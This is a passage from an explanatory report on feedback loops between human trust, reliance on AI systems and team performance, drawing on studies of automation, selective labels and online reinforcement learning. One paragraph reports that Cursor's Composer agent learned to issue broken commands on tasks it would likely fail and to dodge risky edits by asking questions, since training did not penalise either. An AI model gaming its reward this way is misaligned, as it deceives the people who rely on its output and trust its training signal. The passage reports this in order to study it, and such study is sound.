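The size of the gain matters as much as its sign. With a gain above 1, a change in trust keeps growing until the reliance curve flattens out. With a gain below 1, the total change in trust is the initial change divided by (1 − gain), so a negative gain makes the total smaller than the initial change. For example, with a gain of −0.5, an initial rise of 10 points ends up as a rise of about 6.7.

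To estimate the gain, one needs the slope of that curve. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, give one for a simulated juice pasteurisation plant, where operators switch between automatic and manual control. In their simulation, the use of automation follows an S-shaped curve:

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (x + 0.09)))

Here x is the operator's trust in the automation minus their self-confidence, which is their trust in their own manual control. When trust and self-confidence are equal, r is 61%, a slight bias towards automation. The curve is steepest where r is 50%, and its slope there is 5.13 / 4, or about 1.28. A gain above 1 therefore requires a − h to be greater than 1 / 1.28, or about 0.78, which means the machine would have to get at least 78 more cases right in every 100 than the person.

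This figure is an illustration, not a measured threshold. It combines a curve from one simulated plant with the averaging formula, and it assumes that self-confidence stays constant and that trust and performance share one scale from 0 to 1. Still, it suggests that better performance alone rarely makes trust run away. On yes-or-no questions, a person who guesses gets half right, so the gap cannot exceed 0.5 unless the person does worse than chance. The gain then stays below about 0.64, and the loop can amplify a small change in trust at most 2.8 times.

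The curve describes many simulated operators together, but a single operator's reliance can change more abruptly. Gao and Lee note that participants in the experiment behind their simulation tended to use automatic control for all of a four-minute trial or none of it. When an operator is about to switch, a tiny rise in trust can take reliance from 0 to 1, a far steeper slope than 1.28. If the slope were above 20, an ability gap of 0.05 would be enough for runaway change.

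In other settings, trust may have little effect on how much people use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once, with optional automation. Using the automation 10% more was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but the aviators' answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. They switched it on more often for some kinds of task than for others, and followed its prompts more often when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust, but it gives no sign of a strong one.

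In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 participants supervised a swarm of drones that recommended which objects to collect. Participants relied more on the recommendations when these were more reliable, and trust mediated a significant part of this effect. Reliance can also increase without an increase in trust, as in research cited by the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), where assertive wording made people rely more on an AI. Such a change in reliance affects performance directly, so it can start the feedback loop without a prior change in trust.

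### Judging the machine by the team's results

In the formula, trust follows the team's results. If the person could judge the machine's work separately, trust would instead follow the machine's ability, *a*. That ability does not depend on how much the person relies on the machine, so the gain would be zero and there would be no feedback loop.

The operators in Gao and colleagues' model rate the planner by the number of victims the team finds per minute, including victims the operators find by driving the robots themselves. The real operators seem to have partly separated the planner's performance from the team's, since they complained about the planner's routes as well as the number of victims found.

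The table shows where reliance settles under Gao and Lee's curve in two invented cases, if the person's self-confidence equals their actual ability.

| Ability | Trust follows the team's results | Trust follows the machine's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 50%, person 80% | Reliance 44%, team 67% right | Reliance 25%, team 72% right |
| Machine 80%, person 50% | Reliance 86%, team 76% right | Reliance 88%, team 76% right |

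With the weaker machine, the loop is balancing, and the team settles 13 points below what the person would achieve alone. The person judges the machine by the team's results, which their own good work raises, so the machine looks better than it is. Judging the machine by its own results reduces reliance and recovers 5 of the 13 points. The other 8 are lost because of the shape of the curve, which leaves some reliance even on a machine that the person correctly considers worse. With the stronger machine, the choice between team results and machine results makes little difference.

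### Whether teams perform at the average

Because an average lies between the two numbers that go into it, no team could beat its better member if the formula were exact. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a test of this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

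Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that a simple average of the partners' performance cannot explain how well human-AI teams did. Overall, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23), which is consistent with averaging. However, teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better partner (g = −0.54) but better than the people alone when the people were (g = 0.46), and an average cannot exceed the higher of the two values.

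Two tasks that they take from a single earlier paper show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula gives the hotel result if people followed the AI on 78% of reviews, since 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 is about 69. For the bird result, reliance would have to be −113%, which is impossible. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy at classifying birds by 9 points, although the sign condition implies it should have lowered it because they were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

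Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), reports a less encouraging pattern for generative AI. It used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers, with small human audits. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that compared them with the better of the two partners working alone, they did worse (g = −0.35). Teams outperformed people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the people were stronger. This is closer than the 2024 results to what averaging the two partners would predict, although the experiments vary widely and few tested the AI alone.

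The type of interaction may explain part of the disagreement. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. The paper estimates that, after adjusting for question difficulty and people's abilities, GPT-4o improved people's performance by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

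The gain with Llama is hard to reconcile with averaging, because its users were better than the model and still improved with its help. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. They always worked without the AI first, so practice could have contributed, but a separate analysis that allowed for learning and fatigue supported the main results.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older experiments in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The averaging formula predicts this, because with a = 0 performance is (1 − r) × h, which is lower than h whenever people rely on the AI at all. Overall, these teams still did better than people alone or the AI alone, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would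 have made by always choosing correctly between the two answers. The sign condition is therefore a better guide to systems that give people a finished recommendation, such as the claims AI, than to systems they can question and argue with.

Most experiments of this sort test only part of the loop. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. The typical study had one session with about 30 tasks. Participants who never find out how well the team did cannot adjust their trust to its results, so studies without this feedback measure how reliance affects performance but not how performance affects trust.

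Teams with feedback slightly outperformed their better member (g = 0.12), while teams without it did slightly worse than theirs (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference is tentative, and no study varied feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues also looked at changes over time in three studies with suitable data. Participants moved towards the AI only when it was better and they had informative signals.

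### Which cases the person hands over

The averaging formula fails when people choose well between their own judgement and the machine's. It can be corrected by adding one term:

P = r × a + (1 − r) × h + C

C is the covariance, across cases, between reliance and the machine's advantage over the person. It is positive if people use the machine mainly where it is better, zero if they use it at random, and negative if they use it mainly where the person is better. For the bird images, if people followed the AI half the time, the average would be 77% and C would be 13 percentage points.

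With this term, the sign of the loop depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the extra cases that the person hands over when trust rises. The overall abilities a and h no longer determine the sign.

Suppose that 80 of the office's 100 daily claims are routine and 20 are unusual, and that the clerk now makes mistakes too.

| Claims | AI correct | Clerk correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80 routine | 79 | 74 |
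| 20 unusual | 16 | 19 |
| All 100 | 95 | 93 |

If a clerk hands over routine claims first, the number handled correctly rises from 93 to 98. Up to that point, more reliance improves results, so the loop is reinforcing. If trust keeps rising, the clerk starts to hand over unusual claims as well, the number falls to 95, and the loop becomes balancing. This change comes when the clerk has handed over 80 claims, which is also the best level of reliance, so falling results are a sign that the clerk is relying on the AI too much. Under the simple formula, the loop would always be reinforcing and the office should leave every claim to the AI, because the AI is better overall.

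The warning depends on the clerk knowing which claims are unusual. In the drone experiment by Hussein and colleagues, more reliable recommendations led participants to accept more of the good ones but reject fewer of the bad ones. When people's trust rises for good and bad recommendations alike, they hand over good and bad cases together, which brings the team's performance back towards the average.

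A team also has more to gain if its members make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors.

An office can also decide the split in advance and send all unusual claims to the clerk. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A fixed split keeps C positive without asking the clerk to judge the AI on each claim. It also weakens the loop, because the clerk's trust no longer determines how much work the AI gets.

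### Speed against accuracy

So far performance has meant accuracy, but people also value speed, and a faster machine can be less accurate. In *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019), Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass argue that earlier models based trust on either the automation's reliability or its speed, and so missed how the two interact. Their model includes both, as well as how each person trades one off against the other. They calibrated and tested it with data from 33 people who supervised a robot swarm collecting targets. The simulation closely reproduced how often people relied on the automated aid and how many targets they collected.

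Such a compromise can change the sign of the loop even if nobody's ability changes. Return to the clerk who catches every error, so that the AI trails by 0.05 on accuracy. Suppose a claim scores 1 for speed if the AI pays it at once and 0.8 if it waits for a check, which puts the AI ahead by 0.20. If the clerk gives speed a weight of w and accuracy the remaining 1 − w, the AI's overall advantage is:

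0.20 × w − 0.05 × (1 − w) = 0.25 × w − 0.05

This is zero when w is 0.2. The loop is balancing for a clerk who gives speed less than a fifth of the weight and reinforcing for one who gives it more. A clerk can move from the first to the second during a storm, when customers are waiting and speed seems more urgent. Less checking then looks like an improvement to the clerk, whose trust in the AI rises further, while a manager who counts only wrong payments sees worse results and has reason to cut the AI's authority.

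## More authority, more data: when use improves the machine

So far we have assumed that the machine's ability is fixed, so relying on it more only gives that ability more weight in the team's results. But many AI systems learn from the work they do. In loop R2 of the military planning model, giving such a system more authority produces more data, which improves its performance. Maathuis and Cools note in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* that the extra data may also raise computing costs. If the loop works as they describe, a machine that starts out worse than the person can become better than them through use, so its early results are a poor guide to its later ones.

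### What each link requires

Authority brings new data only if the machine's actions reveal something the team would not otherwise find out. In the claims office, a claim the clerk settles can be as good a training example as one the AI settles, so the AI could learn from 100 claims a day without any authority. A lender, by contrast, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

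Data improve performance only if someone retrains the machine on them and the examples resemble the cases it will face. The data also have to record the right outcome. If the office trained its AI to avoid complaints, for instance, the AI would learn to overpay.

Better performance leads to more authority only if a manager notices the improvement and changes the rules; otherwise the loop breaks. Managers react to perceived performance, so they may give an AI more authority when a measurement overstates its performance, even if its ability hasn't improved.

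### A coding assistant retrained every few hours

Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, predicted a programmer's next edit and suggested it, and the programmer could accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor trained the model on programmers' responses, using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave the company plenty of responses to learn from.

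In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then:

expected reward of showing a suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This method needs responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version measure the quality of that version's choices. Releasing each version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Here authority does bring data, because users can accept or reject only the suggestions they are shown.

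The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

The company later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that a full cycle of collecting responses, retraining, testing for regressions and releasing a new version takes about five hours. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

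These gains are modest, but they come from live use and support the first two links of the loop. Neither account reports whether users then gave the system more authority.

The Composer team also found two problems with training on user responses. At first, they discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it faced no penalty for code it didn't write. The team noticed the effect on editing rates and changed the reward. Without that change, training on more data would have led the agent to write less and less code.

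### Outcomes seen only for the actions taken

The unwritten code is an example of a wider problem called selective labels. A label is the recorded right answer for a case, and labels are selective when a decision determines which cases get one. If the claims office investigates only the claims that its AI flags as suspicious, it never learns how much fraud the AI missed.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender with this problem. In each of 500 rounds, the lender received a new batch of applicants, accepted those whose predicted risk was low enough and observed which of them repaid. It then retrained its model on everyone it had accepted so far. The researchers repeated the simulation 100 times and compared the model with one that also learned from the outcomes of rejected applicants.

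In a test on accepted applicants, about 1.4% of the loans the lender's model would choose went bad. In a test on a representative sample of all applicants, about 21% did. The accepted applicants had already passed the lender's filter, so the first test contained few of the risky cases that the model might misjudge.

More data gradually improved the model's choices over the rounds, but it stayed an average of 6 percentage points behind the model that had data on every outcome. Selective labels thus weakened the link from data to performance. They also distorted the link from performance to authority. A manager who saw a bad-loan rate of 1.4% might well raise the model's lending limit, although the true rate was 15 times higher.

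In some cases, more data of the same kind do not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example. Nine in ten loan applicants belong to one group and one in ten to another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's score by the same amount. If the number starts above zero, the lender accepts only the small group and sees that everyone in it repays. Retraining then raises the number as far as it can go, whereas a lender that saw every outcome would set it to zero.

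Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants in each. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as well as training on the latest accepted applicants alone. The most successful method assumed the worst about rejected applicants, within limits based on whether similar accepted applicants had repaid. But to set those limits, the lender must know how much the chance of repayment changes between slightly different applicants, which it cannot learn from accepted applicants alone.

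The most direct remedy is to accept some cases that the machine would reject. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from a company that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of loans approved normally. Random approval gave the company an unbiased test of its model, but the bad loans were expensive.

Choosing the exceptions more carefully can reduce the losses they cause. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used job applications to a large American company to compare two models that choose whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other raised the scores of applicants whose chances were uncertain, so that it would learn more from the results.

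| Who chooses the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model that picks the best predictions | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the researchers had to infer how applicants whom the recruiters never interviewed would have done. The exploring model's estimated rate was 5 percentage points lower than that of the model that only picked applicants with the best predictions, but still far higher than the recruiters' rate. In simulations where the quality of applicants changed over time, Li and colleagues found that exploring models also learned about the changes more effectively. The other model collected less varied data, because it selected fewer people to interview from groups it had little data on.

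In medicine, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe, and making those decisions at random is often unacceptable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore proposes judging a model by real outcomes where they are certain and, in other cases, by experts' estimates of what would have happened. The model's score is then only as reliable as those estimates.

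### Fewer corrections to learn from

A correction is a particularly useful training example because it pairs a case the machine got wrong with the right answer. In the claims office, the number of corrections depends on how many of the 100 daily proposals the clerk checks.

| Proposals checked | Corrections | Errors stored as if correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| None (automatic approval) | 0 | 5 |

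Each row has the same number of stored claims, but as the AI gains authority, the files contain fewer corrections and more of the AI's own mistakes. More authority then brings worse data, which reverses the sign of the first link.

An experiment on the effort of making corrections offers indirect evidence. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures but presented them as the work of an AI. Each participant judged ten figures, and the analysis covered the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct values.

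People who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures. They also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% in the other group). Fewer corrections do not always mean worse training data, since some of the missing corrections would have been mistakes.

In the same experiment, participants with a favourable attitude to AI let more errors through and were less accurate. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that corrections become rarer as trust grows. Participants also caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Training a machine on these corrections would do the least to reduce its conceptual mistakes.

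However, whether the machine's first three figures were all right or all wrong did not change how many corrections people made later in the same short session. Automatic approval might still have a much larger effect than extra typing, because it removes the occasion for a correction.

Longer tasks also reduce how often users give feedback. Composer's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect more capable agents to work in the background for hours. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Whether the agent learns more overall depends on whether the clearer judgements make up for the smaller number.

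### Training on decisions the machine has influenced

When a clerk approves an AI's proposal, the decision often becomes a training example for the next version, which then learns partly from the AI's own output. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses this process using a model in which people make decisions with a machine's help and the next machine learns to reproduce those decisions. Each version is better than the last if people improve on the machine's proposals, and worse if they make the proposals worse. Quality stops changing when people's decisions are exactly as good as the proposals. This can happen at several levels of quality, so the final level may depend on how good the first version was.

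To see which way the process might go, they ran an experiment with 1,408 participants. In each of ten puzzles, participants chose which of 18 items to pack to get the highest total value within a weight limit. The researchers could calculate the best solution to each puzzle, which a company usually cannot do for real cases. Some participants worked alone, and others received suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

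Participants working alone under the same payment scheme reached 90.9%. With the weakest model's suggestions they reached 89.4%, which was far better than the model but not significantly worse than working alone. With the strongest model they reached 92.6%, hardly better than the model's own 92%. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a company starting with any of these models would probably end up with one at around 92%.

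This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The researchers didn't retrain any model on the participants' answers, and they assumed that each new model would match its users' performance perfectly. Their puzzles also made bad suggestions easy to detect, because the screen showed the value of both the participant's solution and the model's. Even so, participants sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's. They followed better models more often, but when they departed from a good model's suggestion, they were more likely to make it worse.

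A company that lacks the right answers can only measure how closely its model matches its users' decisions. This measure can't detect errors when users approve everything. If the clerk accepts all 100 proposals, an AI trained on those decisions can match them perfectly and still make the same 5 errors a day.

### One machine, two resting states

When use does improve the machine, the loop can have two different outcomes. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A person gets half of all cases right, so h = 0.5. The machine starts at 0.3 and improves with reliance, r:

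a = 0.3 + 0.6 × r

Putting this into the averaging formula gives the team's performance:

P = r × (0.3 + 0.6 × r) + (1 − r) × 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.2 × r + 0.6 × r²

| Reliance | Machine's ability | Team's performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 1/6 | 40% | 48.3% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 70% | 63.3% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

Team performance falls as reliance rises from zero to one sixth, then improves with any further reliance. Between one sixth and one third, more reliance helps even though the machine is still worse than the person, because the extra practice improves its work on all the cases it already handles, and this outweighs the loss on the newly transferred ones. The sign of the loop therefore depends on how fast the machine learns as well as on who is currently better. In a cautious trial at 20% reliance, team performance would be 48.4%, slightly worse than the person alone, which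 might lead a manager to scrap a machine that could reach 90%.

Now let trust move towards the team's performance, and let reliance follow trust along an S-shaped curve:

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (trust − 0.7)))

Reliance is 50% when trust is 0.7, and k sets how steeply it rises around that point. Trust comes to rest where it equals the performance that it produces. With k = 20, there are three such levels:

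| Trust | Reliance | Machine's ability | What happens after a small change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 31% | Trust returns to this level |
| 0.82 | 91% | 85% | Trust moves further away |
| 0.87 | 96% | 88% | Trust returns to this level |

The middle level is a tipping point. Suppose two offices buy the same machine, but trust starts at 0.80 in the first and 0.83 in the second. In the first office, the team's performance is about 0.79, slightly below trust, so trust and then reliance fall. The machine gets less practice, and the office ends up hardly using it. In the second, performance is slightly above trust, so trust rises and the office settles into heavy use. The machine's ability ends up at 31% in the first office and 88% in the second, and someone comparing them later might wrongly conclude that the first office had bought a worse product.

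Heavy use is also fragile. If trust falls by about 6 points, from 0.87 to 0.81, that is enough to start the decline. To return to heavy use, the office would have to raise trust from 0.50 to above 0.82, a gain of more than 32 points.

Two resting states are possible only if reliance responds sharply to trust. With k = 5.13, the steepness that Gao and Lee found in their simulated plant, only the low state remains, with trust near 0.49, reliance at 25% and the machine's ability at 45%. The loop gain exceeds 1 at some level of trust only if k is above about 7.4. With the curve centred on 0.7, two resting states require a k above about 19.4, though a k just over 7.4 would be enough if the centre were near 0.54. Two resting states are therefore more plausible for individual operators who use automation for everything or nothing than for large groups whose members change their minds at different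 times.

The example also assumes that the machine loses ability as soon as people use it less. A real system usually keeps what it has learned until conditions change. If the machine in the heavily used office stayed at 88%, the tipping point would drop from 0.82 to about 0.71, so trust could fall by 15 points and still recover. But trust that had already settled near 0.50 would not recover, even with the same machine. At 2% reliance, the machine would raise the team's performance by less than one percentage point, so a person who judges it by the team's results would have almost no reason to trust it more.

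## How trust is lost and why it may not return

People can go on distrusting a machine long after engineers have fixed its faults. In the example of the two offices, trust stayed low because the machine lost ability without practice. But an office can also avoid a machine that already works well, because people who don't use it have few chances to learn that it does. The decline usually starts with a few visible failures, and researchers have measured how much each one lowers trust.

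### The cost of a failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 trials. Participants first studied a set of pictures. In each trial they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, read the aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

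| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust (scale of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust two and a half to three times as much as a comparable success raised it. For participants who were right both times, trust rose by 1.2 after the aid succeeded and fell by 3.7 after it failed. With changes of that size, trust stays level only if the aid is right in about 76% of trials, since 0.76 × 1.2 roughly equals 0.24 × 3.7.

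The loss of trust also depended on the outcome. When participants had first chosen correctly, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they ignored it, although the aid was equally wrong in both cases. If this carries over to the claims office, an error that the clerk catches damages trust less than one that reaches a customer.

The aid's overall reliability did not change how strongly people reacted to a single success or failure. Final trust still differed across the three groups (57, 74 and 82 points) because the less reliable aids failed more often.

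Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn this asymmetry into a formula:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds another fixed amount, usually larger, to β. In one illustration, a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50. With those weights, trust in a machine that is right 95% of the time eventually settles at 0.88, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.48.

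The formula also makes trust change more slowly with experience, because α and β grow and each new case counts for less. Suppose α starts at 60 and β at 40. A failure on the first case cuts trust from 0.60 to 0.40, but after 100 successes it cuts trust only from 0.98 to 0.96. A bad record is also slow to overcome. If the machine gets half of its first 100 cases right, trust falls to 0.29, and it then takes 74 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.50. This last calculation goes beyond the model's assumption that the machine's ability never changes.

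Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Some participants did not fit the pattern. Four reported very low trust almost throughout, and others' trust swung widely.

The loss of trust may depend on the kind of failure as well as the number of failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews research in which trust fell most after a robot's first failure and less after later ones. It suggests that people may adapt more easily to a failure that recurs in the same form than to varied, unpredictable failures.

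### Improvement that people do not notice

Trust does not necessarily recover when a machine becomes more reliable. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge the dominant colour of images over 300 trials, with an automated recommendation each time. Trust fell, as expected, in a group whose recommendations went from 100% to 50% correct, but it also fell in a group whose recommendations went from 50% to 100% correct. It rose only in a third group, whose recommendations improved from 70% to 100% correct.

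Participants did not learn whether their answers were right, which may explain part of this result. Without feedback, a person can judge the machine only by how often it agrees with them. If the machine is right with probability a, the person with probability h, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-way choice with probability:

a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If someone is right 65% of the time, a machine that improves from 50% to 100% accuracy goes from agreeing with them on 50% of images to 65%, so even a perfect machine looks mediocre to them. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%, and the improvement is much easier to notice. This fits another finding by Rittenberg and colleagues, that reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in themselves. Agreement rates don't explain why trust rose in the 70% group, where agreement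 for the first person would have risen only from 56% to 65%, so early impressions probably mattered as well.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports two follow-up experiments in which 80 people answered before and after seeing an aid's recommendation. Trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or deteriorated. When participants disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant by itself. Reliance can therefore begin to recover while reported trust stays the same.

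Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then supplied the missing feedback by showing another 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust did not follow reliability as they had expected. People who began with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even as its accuracy fell to 50%. Seeing results is evidently not always enough to correct a first impression. However, these were long online sessions with little at stake, and some participants may have kept giving similar ratings out of habit.

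### From belief to a change of control

Gao and Lee's 2006 model, the source of the S-shaped reliance curve used earlier, distinguishes between what a person believes about a machine, how much they trust it, and whether they use it. Each trial in the model has four steps.

The first is belief. If the operator can see how well the machine performs, belief moves part of the way towards its true ability:

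new belief = old belief + (ability − old belief) / b₁

A clear display has a b₁ close to 1, and a poor one has a larger b₁. If the operator cannot see the machine's performance, belief drifts back towards its initial value instead:

new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / b₀

Trust then follows belief with a delay:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief + random variation

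Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual control in the same way. The third step calculates the operator's preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence.

Finally, the operator compares this preference with a threshold, θ. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when the preference falls below −θ and switches back only when it rises above +θ. Between those values, the operator stays in the current mode.

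The table follows an operator whose self-confidence stays at 0.50 while a fault cuts the machine's ability from 0.90 to 0.10. The case is invented and leaves out random variation, but b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 are values that Gao and Lee used.

| Trial | Machine's ability | Belief | Trust | Preference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.40 | Automatic |
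| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.31 | Manual |

By the second trial the operator already believes that the machine is worse than they are, but they keep using it until the fifth.

Gao and Lee compared 100 simulated operators with 24 real ones who had run the simulated pasteurisation plant, in which faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time across the four experimental conditions. The fit is good, but the researchers chose some of the model's settings to match the data.

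In sensitivity tests on the condition with the 79% fit, removing the inertia of trust (s = 1) lowered the fit only to 77%. Removing the threshold lowered it to 6%, because the simulated operators then switched back and forth within a trial, which real operators seldom did. The plant data therefore strongly support the threshold but give much less support to the delay between belief and trust.

The difference between people's trust in a system and their confidence in themselves also does not fully explain when they rely on it. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) reached this conclusion in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, which fitted a model in which trust and self-confidence affect each other to data from 340 people. Their conclusion is consistent with an earlier experiment in which people relied on a system they trusted less than themselves.

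### When only users can see how good the machine is

People can tell how well some machines work without relying on them. Gao and Lee's example is radar, which air traffic controllers can watch even when they do not act on what it displays. With other machines, people have to use them to find out. For example, they must let a photocopier sort some pages to learn whether it sorts them properly.

If engineers repair the machine in the table after trial 5 and its performance stays visible, the operator's belief rises at once, and they return to automatic control after 5 more trials. If its performance is hidden, their belief only drifts slowly towards its initial level. With b₀ = 50, the value Gao and Lee used, an operator who first expected an ability of 0.90 would take about 90 trials to return. One who first expected 0.70 would return only through a lucky random fluctuation, because their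 preference could not otherwise rise above 0.20.

In Gao and Lee's simulation, operators went back to repaired automation sooner when they could see its ability all the time. They suggest that this may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In one experiment, trust in an improved pump controller never fully recovered, while in others people returned to repaired automation without delay.

Observing a machine's performance normally forms a balancing loop that brings people's beliefs about it closer to the truth. People who trust the machine too little may stop using it, which breaks the loop because they no longer see evidence that it works better than they think. Too much trust is easier to correct, because people who overrate a machine keep using it and can revise their view if they notice its failures.

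This part of the theory has less support than the rest. In the plant experiment, every trial began under automatic control, so Gao and Lee treated the automation as always visible. The value of b₀ made hardly any difference to the fit, so the data can't show whether distrust fades when people have no new evidence. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that single sessions can't show whether effects last, so longer studies would help.

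### The price of another try

A person can permanently stop using a good machine without making any error of reasoning. *Trusting* (2024), a paper in mathematical sociology, models someone who repeatedly decides whether to trust an institution. This person correctly updates their estimate of its trustworthiness after each result but considers only the next decision. The paper derives the probability that they ever stop trusting. If they learn only by trusting, they then get no new evidence to change their estimate, so a run of bad luck can end their trust permanently.

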